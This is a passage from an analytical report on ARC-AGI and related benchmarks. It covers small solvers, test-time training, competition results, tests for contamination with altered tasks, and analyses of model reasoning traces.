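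To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in whether they were trained on ARC-like tasks, then test both with the same harness and amount of computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize noted that it had not yet tested a version of o3 without the ARC training. The o3 that OpenAI released four months later could not serve as this comparison, because OpenAI had also changed the model and its computation.

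## Systems built under tight compute limits

A small system that solves ARC-AGI tasks is a counterexample to the claim that such tasks require large scale. Many developers of small systems publish their code and describe their hardware, so the argument does not depend on guesses about undisclosed training compute. But a system with few parameters may have learned from a larger model's output, and a system that uses little compute to answer a task may have required a lot of compute to train.

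Developers usually test small systems on public evaluation tasks, which they can study in advance, while competition entries run on hidden tasks.

### Networks trained from scratch

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network from random values for each puzzle. The network has 76,000 parameters, trains only on that puzzle, and produces one answer. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2 and 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, where it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

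The method relies on the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that allows the shortest full account of the data:

description length = bits to state the rule + bits to correct its mistakes

Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs of 10 × 10 cells. Listing all 300 cells, each in one of ten colours, takes about 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 80 bits to state and reproduces every cell reduces the total to 80. A 30-bit rule that gets 40 cells wrong is worse. Each correction must give a position and a colour, which takes about 11 bits, so the total is nearly 500. CompressARC can't try every rule, so it adjusts its network in small steps to reduce an approximation of this total. The network starts with some priors, even though it is untrained, because Liao and Gu designed it to treat rotated and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike.

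Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) applies one small network repeatedly to the same puzzle. It keeps a current answer and a hidden state, a set of numbers that can hold partial results. The network first updates the hidden state several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the previous hidden state. It then uses the hidden state to revise the answer. TRM repeats this cycle up to 16 times. During training, it receives feedback on the answer after each cycle, so it learns to correct earlier errors. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

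CompressARC has no pretraining and learns each task using only that task's examples. Chollet and colleagues put TRM in the same category, but TRM trains on all the tasks together and also on ConceptARC, a related collection of puzzles.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, independent developer mvakde also disputes TRM's parameter count of 7 million. TRM has more than 100 million additional parameters in its embeddings, which identify the puzzle the network is working on. In mvakde's view, these make TRM more like a lookup table, and the 7 million should count only as "active" weights.

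mvakde's own system is a plain transformer, the design behind most language models, without TRM's repeated refinement. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took an hour and a half on one graphics card, at a rental cost of 67 cents. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had 28 million parameters and scored 27.5% for $2. mvakde called that version 333 times cheaper than TRM, which implies a cost of about $670 for TRM.

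Since the plain transformer matched TRM, repeated refinement is not necessary for a score of about 45%. mvakde also removed or changed parts of the system to find out what the score depended on:

| Version | ARC-AGI-1, public set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 44% |
| Trained to predict inputs as well as outputs | about 40% |
| Cells numbered in one sequence instead of by position in the grid | 24% |
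| No separate embedding for each task | 24% |
| A new model trained on each task alone | 20% |

Numbering the cells in one sequence hides the shape of the grid. If a marker follows each row, the cell directly below another comes 11 places later in the sequence when the grid is ten cells wide, and 21 places later when it is 20 cells wide. A model given only the sequence has to learn that both distances mean "directly below", but a model given coordinates does not. mvakde built in the coordinates as a prior, though ARC-AGI lets solvers assume simple geometry.

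Training on each task alone reduced the score to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. More than half of the full system's score therefore depended on learning from other ARC tasks. mvakde remarks that the training set contains every concept the evaluation set requires, so a network could score well by recombining concepts from its training.

mvakde's system trained on the evaluation tasks' example pairs, which every solver receives, but not on the answers. Critics accused mvakde of training on the test. mvakde accepts a narrower criticism, that solvers normally receive tasks one at a time and can't learn from all of them together.

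More computation helps small networks too. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a simplified version of TRM that scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 after training on the same data as TRM for the same number of passes. It overtook TRM's best ARC-AGI-1 score about halfway through training. A related model, URM, reached 53.8% and 16.0%, but it had four network blocks instead of two and trained for twice as many passes.

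*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes the highest-scoring network trained from scratch, a transformer with 75 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for markers such as the end of a row. Like mvakde's model, it receives the position of each cell. Cognizant trained it on rotated, reflected, recoloured and enlarged versions of ARC-related puzzles, including the evaluation tasks' example pairs.

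The system answers a puzzle by transforming it in several ways, solving each version and reversing the transformation on each answer. It discards answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size, and ranks the rest by the probability the model assigns them across the versions. In one comparison, training the model to predict four tokens ahead instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

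Training and testing took a little over four hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and the system scored 76%. A faster version took 17 minutes and scored about 44%. Combining eight separately trained models raised the score from 76% to about 80%, a much smaller gain than the one between the 17-minute and four-hour versions.

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usually used for training, so the four-hour run used no more than about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 was trained with about 20,000 times as many and scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-4.5 was trained with several million times as many and scored 10%. The comparison favours Cognizant's model, which was trained for this one kind of puzzle and tested on public tasks, but differences in the tasks can't plausibly account for such a large gap in compute.

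The table gives the developers' own results or ARC Prize's summaries of them. The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from public tasks.

| System | Parameters | Hardware or cost | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 for each puzzle | 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070 | 20% | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | not stated | $0.67 in total | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | 7 million, plus embeddings | about $670, implied by mvakde | 45% | 8% |
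| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | just over 4 hours on an H100 | 76% | 17% |

On the log-odds scale used by the simplest item response model, Cognizant's model falls by about 2.7 units between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5, which scored 65.7% and 9.9%, falls by about 2.9 units. The drop between the two tests therefore does not by itself show that small networks are unusually brittle.

AlexNot is a symbolic program search that uses no neural network. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), more than TRM did. Icecuber, the program search from 2020, scored 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A developer can read the public tasks and write operations that suit them, so the same score on hidden tasks would be stronger evidence.

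### How test-time training works

The winning competition entries of 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples of the very task it is about to solve. The model already knows how to read and write grids. A typical system then goes through these steps for each task:

1. It makes practice problems from the examples. If a task has three pairs, the system shows the model two of them and trains it to produce the output of the third. Each pair takes a turn as the missing one.
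2. It multiplies the practice problems by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The eight possible orientations turn three problems into 24, and 100 recolourings of each would make 2,400.
3. It trains the model briefly on these problems.
4. It generates candidate answers to the real test input.
5. It checks how probable the model finds each candidate when the task is rotated or recoloured, and submits the best two.
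6. It discards the changes to the weights before the next task.

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many systems train a small addition instead, a method known as LoRA. The original matrix of weights, W, stays fixed, and the system learns two narrow matrices, A and B:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million numbers. With a width of 256, A and B together contain about 1.3 million, so there are a fifth as many numbers to train.

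N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* gives scores before and after test-time training. A model with 50 million parameters solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with one direct answer per task. It solved 47.75% with test-time training, 128 candidates from altered versions of each task, and two attempts. The extra candidates and second attempt account for part of this gain, so it overstates the effect of test-time training.

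Over the range tested, ordinary scaling improved the score much less than changing how the system used the model at test time. Training the same model on 30 times as many tokens raised its direct score from 0.75% to 9.0%. A model nearly nine times as large scored 9.25% after a run that used more than twice as much compute.

Test-time training adds no information from outside the task, so in Chollet's terms it makes better use of the same experience. But it depends on what the model learned beforehand. CompressARC, which also trains during the test but had no earlier training, reached only 20%.

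### NVARC and the compute behind a small model

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with 24.03% on the private set at a cost of $0.20 per task. Its entry combined a test-time-trained language model with components based on TRM. The language model came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and had at most 4 billion parameters. Before the competition run, the team trained it on 3.26 million samples, most of them made by altering a smaller set of synthetic puzzles.

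The $0.20 per task covers only the competition run. Four graphics processors running for 12 hours provide 48 processor-hours, or 12 minutes of processor time for each of the 240 hidden tasks. That works out to a rental price of $1 per processor-hour.

The earlier training used much more compute. If Alibaba trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the 36 trillion tokens it reported for Qwen3, the rule of thumb for pretraining compute gives about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, almost three times as many as for GPT-3. NVARC's entry is small compared with a current commercial model, but it is not evidence that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-2 without large-scale pretraining.

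Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, tested how much further training could improve a later released version of NVARC's model, running their systems under the competition's limits on the 120 semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The released model averaged 28.96%. Training it further on 1,920 real tasks raised the average to 31.72%, and better scheduling across the four processors raised it to 33.06%. Scores from runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of about two points, so the gain is modest but probably real.

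They also generated 95,993 synthetic tasks from 12,000 rules. They kept a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a set of test grids, and checked that 12 simple shortcuts failed on each task. No model trained on these tasks did better than the one trained on real tasks. One possible reason is that the synthetic tasks looked different. Outputs had the same shape as inputs in 10.2% of synthetic pairs, compared with 69.8% of pairs in the public evaluation set. The released model had already learned from NVARC's own synthetic puzzles, so the result does not show that those puzzles were useless.

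### Competition results from 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize (2024) launched the competition to test whether progress towards AGI needed new ideas, when most people expected larger language models to be enough. In the first year, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%. The team with that score, MindsAI, did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects with 53.5%.

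| Year | Hidden tasks | First prize | Score | Limit for a 12-hour offline run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | one graphics processor |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% | four L4 graphics processors |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% | four L4 graphics processors |

In 2025 the ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching the 85% score required for the prize, but that closing the efficiency gap still needed new science. Eleven months later, entrants passed 85% within the competition's limits.

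The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (APA-OTS, 2026), reports that Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track against 3,543 teams. She worked with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project. Her system scored 91.25% using open-source AI without internet access, and four teams passed 85%. The release does not say which task set produced these scores, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* bases the award for reaching 85% on the private tasks.

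The press release does not give the size of Chen's model, but the hardware limits it. The four processors have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 96 in total. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, they can hold at most about 190 billion parameters, and fewer because the calculations also need memory. A larger model would need stronger compression or have to keep some of its weights in slower memory.

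Nguyen and Trinh show how newer open models raised scores on the same hardware. Their best results on the semi-private tasks were:

| Starting model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's Qwen3 model | 4 billion | 34.86% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 56.67% |

Time was the main constraint for the 27-billion-parameter model. At 490 tokens per second, it can write about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each test grid. That is slightly more than o3-preview used for one of the 1,024 samples it drew per task at its higher setting. Nguyen and Trinh limited how long the model could think, gave every grid a long first attempt before starting any second attempts, and had the model write a program that they could check on the examples. These steps and some extra training raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, with most of the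 gain coming from the steps. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model without the time limit.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few for each token, so 6 billion of its parameters are active at a time. The researchers removed the experts that mattered least on sample data, keeping 296 of 512 in each layer. This freed memory for working on more puzzles at once.

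These three scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers made 189 runs on the same semi-private tasks and the table gives the best of them. NVARC's original entry had a reported score of 27.64% on hidden tasks during the 2025 competition but a final score of 24.03% on the private set.

Competition entries for the ARC-AGI-3 games had less hardware. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a limit of one graphics processor and nine hours, with no network access. According to the winners' press release, Chen and Frieder came second of 4,923 teams, 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of Nvidia's team in third. The release gives these differences but not the scores, so we can infer only that Chen and Frieder scored at least 11.86%.

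### Whether large scale is necessary

The case that high scores don't require large scale is strongest for ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's model reached 76% on public tasks with no general pretraining and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Its score might be lower on hidden tasks, but even a 30-point drop would leave it far above GPT-4.5.

Networks trained from scratch have done much worse on ARC-AGI-2. Eight of Cognizant's models together scored about 22%. NVARC and all three of Nguyen and Trinh's systems started from language models pretrained on vast amounts of text, and the larger ones scored higher. The 2026 competition shows that a solver can pass 85% with little computation during the test, but not that it can do so without large-scale training beforehand or without training data that larger models helped produce.

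Cognizant's model shows that extensive training on one kind of puzzle is enough for a high ARC-AGI-1 score, but it doesn't show that large commercial models improved in the same way.

None of the small systems has shown broad ability. Cognizant's transformer can't read text because its vocabulary consists of colours and markers. The simplified TRM's architecture also worked on another kind of problem, in the benchmark PPBench, but its developers trained the network separately for each test instead of reusing it.

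Under Chollet's definition, a system is more intelligent if it learns from less experience within a chosen range of tasks, so being narrow counts less against it. By that standard, CompressARC's score of 20% could be more impressive than a much higher score from a model trained on millions of similar puzzles, because CompressARC learns each rule from a few grids.

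## Tests with altered or unseen tasks

Practice on many similar puzzles can raise a model's score without making it better at unfamiliar ones. Researchers can test for this by changing the tasks. A model that works out each rule from the examples should score about the same on puzzles with different symbols, or on new puzzles of equal difficulty, while a model that relies on practice should score lower. But a lower score is hard to interpret, because the changed tasks may also be harder to read or solve.

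### How a private test can be overfitted without a leak

Keeping tasks private stops developers from training on them, but the public tasks still show roughly what the private ones look like. A developer can therefore overfit a private test without seeing it. ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop for doing this, in which a model invents and solves similar tasks, software checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning behind the confirmed ones.

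With the automatic check, even a weak model can produce useful training material. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, 20 attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A simple calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose a puzzle format allows N equally common kinds of rule, and the developer generates n tasks at random. The share of kinds that appear at least once in training is

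share covered = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

If a generator can produce 100,000 kinds of rule, 100,000 generated tasks cover about 63% of them, 300,000 cover 95%, and a million cover nearly all. A private task that uses one of the covered kinds is new only in its details. But if only 40% of the private tasks use kinds of rule that the generator can produce, the generated tasks can't cover more than 40% of the private test, however many the developer generates. This is the reason to make private tasks differ from public ones, as the foundation did with the ARC-AGI-3 games.

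Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat unlike those they trained on, so training tasks can help even if they only resemble the private test tasks. Chollet and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary memorisation and believe it has raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't say by how much.

Some competition teams, including NVARC, train on synthetic puzzles openly, though Nguyen and Trinh's results show that generating more doesn't always help.

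### Gemini 3 and ARC's colour code

The foundation's published evidence about commercial models comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. People see ARC tasks as coloured grids, but the foundation sends them to language models as lists of whole numbers. Its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both pairings match ARC's colour code.

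A model that knew ARC's ten colours, but not their numbers, would match both 3 and 6 to the right colours by luck only once in 90 tries. Other common colour codes don't fit either. On electrical resistors, 3 is orange and 6 is blue, and in the standard code for text terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material, and it recognised the format from the numbers alone.

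The quotation doesn't show that Google had access to private tasks or generated imitations of them. ARC's public tasks and the software for viewing them have been online since 2019, so a model trained on a large part of the web could easily have learned the colours from them. Some familiarity is also intended, since Chollet and colleagues describe the public training tasks as a way to learn the format and the core knowledge priors that the test assumes.

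The quotation also doesn't show that recognition raised the score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't tell a model what happens to the green cells. Recognition would matter more if it also helped the model recall the rules that ARC tasks tend to use, such as filling enclosed areas or completing a symmetrical pattern. A tester could check this by disguising the format and seeing whether the score fell.

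Reasoning length is weak evidence of how densely a model was trained on similar tasks. Dense training should leave the model less to work out, but length depends heavily on the setting. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with only 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. A short solution may also mean only that the task was easy.

### ARC tasks with new symbols or new examples

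In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Mirchandani and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks as text. The model solved 85 of them with the usual digits. It solved about half as many when the researchers replaced the digits with tokens chosen at random from its vocabulary, even though the rules and the shapes in the grids stayed the same.

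Contamination could explain part of that drop, but so could the difficulty of reading random tokens. Digits are short, common and easy to tell apart, while a random token might be a word fragment with unrelated associations. The model still solved some tasks, so it did not depend entirely on the familiar digits.

A high score on recoded tasks is weak evidence of reasoning if the system was trained on such tasks. Cognizant, for example, trained its transformer on recoloured copies of puzzles, so another change of colours should have little effect on the model's score, whether or not it can handle an unfamiliar rule.

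Another approach is to generate new examples of known rules. Michael Hodel's re-arc has a program for each of the 400 public training tasks in ARC-AGI-1, and each program can produce any number of new grids that follow its task's rule. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) trained a transformer with 1.7 million parameters on re-arc. The model produced a perfect grid for 2.34% of re-arc problems and 0.34% of ARC-AGI-2 problems.

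The score fell by a factor of seven on ARC-AGI-2. Its tasks use rules that the model had not practised, but they are also harder by design, so the unfamiliar rules may not explain the whole drop. The model scored only 2.34% on the kind of problem it was trained on, which is too close to zero for the comparison to be very informative about leading systems.

Ingram and Merritt's other results suggest that a model may not learn a rule even when it has appeared in training, as the coverage calculation above assumes it does. They also trained separate versions of their model on 302 tasks, with 400 examples of each. On 210 of these tasks, the model got over 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. They also reanalysed ViTARC, a study by Li and colleagues that trained a separate network for each of 400 tasks, on up to a million examples. The average success rate was 77.7% on the tasks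 that Ingram and Merritt judged best suited to transformers and 51.9% on the least suited, and one task stayed at zero.

A network can therefore be trained extensively on a single rule and still fail to apply it. Ingram and Merritt attribute this failure to the transformer design and rule out scale and data, but testing one small model can't establish that. Cognizant's transformer, which was about 44 times as large and whose design also gave it the position of every cell, later scored 76% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

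### Letter-string analogies

The longest-running dispute over altered tasks is about letter puzzles. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to university students, along with number matrices modelled on Raven's, verbal analogies and analogies between stories. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students in most settings, without any training on the tasks. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

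Critics replied that the training data contains a lot of text about the ordinary alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) therefore changed the alphabet. They shuffled several letters in some versions and replaced the letters with symbols in others. The prompt gave the new order in full.

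In an invented example, the letters *b* and *u* trade places, so the alphabet begins *a u c d* and later runs *r s t b v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *rst* should change to *rsb*. A solver that still uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *rsu*.

People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in the new order. The models mostly could, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain the whole drop.

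Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that puzzles with an unfamiliar alphabet require counting positions in a list, which language models did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people.

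This supports their claim that GPT-4 could find the relation between the strings, but it answers the original criticism less completely. People solved the same puzzles without a program, so the model still needed help with something that the changed alphabet made difficult for it but not for them. The counting explanation is also less convincing for puzzles that need only the next letter, which the models could usually name, than for puzzles that skip letters.

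Lewis and Mitchell then extended the tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Replacing the digits in the number matrices with symbols did little to lower scores, but moving the blank from its usual corner lowered the GPT models' scores much more than people's. In the story tests, the models' choices depended on the order of the answers. On the most complex letter puzzles, people and models both did badly with either alphabet, and the gap between the ordinary and altered versions shrank. Altering a task is therefore informative only when the original is neither too easy nor too hard.

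The GPT models in this dispute answered without an extended reasoning phase. A reasoning model can write out the new alphabet and count along it, so the results may not hold for the models of 2025 and 2026.

Reasoning models have shown large drops on other altered puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on a text version of Raven-style matrices. When the puzzles had longer rows, a wider range of values and added noise to imitate uncertain perception, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, although it used 3.4 times as many reasoning tokens. R1's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. A program that combines a neural network with explicit rules fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%, so most of the altered puzzles could still be solved from the information given. But the changes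 clearly made the puzzles harder, so the drop alone does not suggest contamination.

### Claude Opus 5 on Witness

A test can also use games that model developers have had no chance to see. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games similar in purpose to ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%.

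Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, but on a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. Ning said this pattern fits training on data for that type of game, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, disagreed. He argued that the first game may not test novelty, since its mechanics are familiar, and that the second may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt added that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, and that researchers would need detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks to judge how broad the gain was.

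Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones than on ARC-AGI-3. He expected developers to focus first on ARC-AGI-3 because it was prominent, then to cover a wider range of tasks as researchers published them. He compared this to coding, where models first saturated small tests such as HumanEval and later became useful as coding agents. On this view, training for a specific test can be an early step toward a more general skill.

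The Decoder's report gives neither the number of games nor the margin of error behind the statistical tie, so the result is hard to weigh. The tests' different scoring systems also complicate the comparison. ARC-AGI-3 squares its penalty for extra moves, so a model that goes from four times the human number of moves to twice the human number raises its score on a level from about 6% to 25%. Under a gentler penalty, the same improvement would look much smaller. The Witness result is therefore a reason to doubt that Opus 5's twentyfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 reflects an equally large general improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from targeted training.

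### Consistency in Humanity's First Exam

Altered tests usually assume that a model would have repeated its original answer if nothing had changed. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of easy questions that Google DeepMind used to test this assumption directly. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

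Google DeepMind's benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has a first question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family on the strict measure, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. Google keeps 432 of the prompts private.

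| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Single answers correct, top five models | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once, top five models | 100% |
| Families with all 16 answers correct, top five models | 85.8% on average |
| Same strict measure, best model (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 92.4% |
| Same strict measure, weakest of 18 models | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families, because 0.978¹⁶ is 0.70. It got all 16 right in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. The top models' inconsistency therefore comes less from random slips than from particular questions that they answer correctly only some of the time.

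These families don't represent everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a first question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, so future versions will have the same bias.

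The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the strict measure needs 16 answers and the published human figure covers only one. On that one attempt, human raters averaged 90.8%, below Astra's single-try score, and at least three of four answered each first question correctly. People are not perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compared people and language models on everyday reasoning questions, found a correlation of only 0.60 between people's accuracy on the first and second presentations. A person who got a question wrong the first time was much more likely to get it wrong the second time, so human errors cluster as well.

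Kelly and colleagues found far smaller gains from extra test-time reasoning on these image tasks than on text and symbolic ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning probably helped less because it starts from what the model has already taken from the picture. If the model has counted five mugs as four, it can reason at length and still give the wrong number.

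*VRIQ* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested models that accept images on visual reasoning puzzles, and used simpler questions about shape, number, position and depth to identify why they failed. About 56% of failures came from perception alone, 43% from perception and reasoning together, and 1% from reasoning alone. A test that changes how a puzzle looks may therefore measure perception more than reasoning. This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI when models receive the grids as numbers, although they still must reconstruct the two-dimensional layout from a line of text.

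Humanity's First Exam measures how reliably models use ordinary skills such as counting, reading and following instructions. It doesn't test how they handle novel tasks, and its planned category for analogical reasoning ended up with no questions. A model could pass every family of questions and still be unable to infer the rules of a new game. But the exam shows that models can be inconsistent even on easy, familiar tasks, so some failures on altered tasks may not be caused by the alteration.

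*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) rewords each question on existing benchmarks several ways, with a median of seven to ten versions, and automatically checks that the meaning stays the same. It calls a model's grasp of a question "reliable" if the model answers every version correctly, "brittle" if it answers only some correctly, and "absent" if it answers none correctly. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined.

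Models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they answer each question. One model might always answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and never the other 20. Another might always answer 60 correctly and get the other 40 right half the time. Both would average 80%. A model that had memorised the published wording would answer the original questions correctly but make many errors on reworded versions.

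### Separating contamination from difficulty

Contamination, harder perception and harder tasks can all lower a score, but they predict different results in further checks:

| Check | Contamination | Harder perception | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take both versions | Little or no drop | Drop if the new format is hard for people too | Drop |
| The model copies or describes the altered input | Succeeds | Makes errors | Succeeds |
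| The tester tells the model the rule | Improves | Errors remain | Improves if finding the rule was the hard part |
| A model trained before the test became public takes both versions | Smaller drop | Similar drop | Similar drop |

Testers need to compare a model with both people and another model that is unlikely to have trained for the test, because human results show only whether a change made the task harder for people. The altered alphabets, for example, may have been harder for GPT-4 in a way that people did not notice.

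The size of a drop also depends on where it starts. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 70% on altered tasks, while people fall from 80% to 70%. The model loses ten percentage points more than people do. On the log-odds scale of the simplest item response curve, the model loses 1.35 units and people lose 0.54. The excess of about 0.8 units could come from contamination or from a difficulty that affects only machines.

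A good study would use pairs of tasks that share a rule and are equally hard for people. One task in each pair would keep the familiar format, and the other would use new symbols. A second set of pairs, also matched for human difficulty, would use rules that do not occur in any public task. Lower scores with new symbols would suggest that the system relies on the familiar format, and lower scores with new rules would suggest that it relies on rules it has practised. Testers would run every task several times to measure how much the answers vary when the task stays the same.

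Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is a partial example of such matching. Epoch AI built it in much the same way as its earlier benchmark of chess puzzles. Software plays random games to a middle position and keeps only positions with one best move. The 100 puzzles come from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret so that developers can't prepare for it.

Models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, and the mystery game may be harder, so a lower score on the mystery game would not be enough to show contamination. Comparing a new model's gains over earlier models on the two games is more informative. If the new model improved greatly at chess puzzles but hardly at all at the mystery game, its developer probably improved its chess in particular. If it improved at both, preparation for the chess benchmark could not explain the whole gain.

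The comparison between ARC-AGI-3 and Witness has a similar form, with Opus 4.8 as the earlier model and Opus 5 as the later one, but it lacks matched games and a human baseline for both tests. A stronger comparison would give familiar and altered puzzles to two copies of a model, one trained with ARC-like tasks and one without. A gain only on the familiar puzzles would mean that the extra training taught skills specific to the test, whereas an equal gain on the altered ones would mean that it taught something more general.

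## What replays and stated rules show about how answers are reached

Altered tasks can show that a model relies on something other than the intended rule, but they rarely show what that is. To find out, researchers read what models write while solving a task, or ask them to state the rule behind an answer. Both methods depend on the written account matching how the model reached its answer.

### ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs

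ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. The analysts first wrote a winning strategy for each public game. They then had AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for recurring mistakes, and a person checked the findings. OpenAI makes GPT-5.5 and Codex, and Anthropic makes Opus 4.7 and Claude Code, so agents from the same companies as the models did much of the analysis.

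In the most common failure, a model correctly identified an action's effect but not its role in the game. To win the game cd82, a player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another action apply the paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero. In cn04, Opus 4.7 found that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was the wrong goal.

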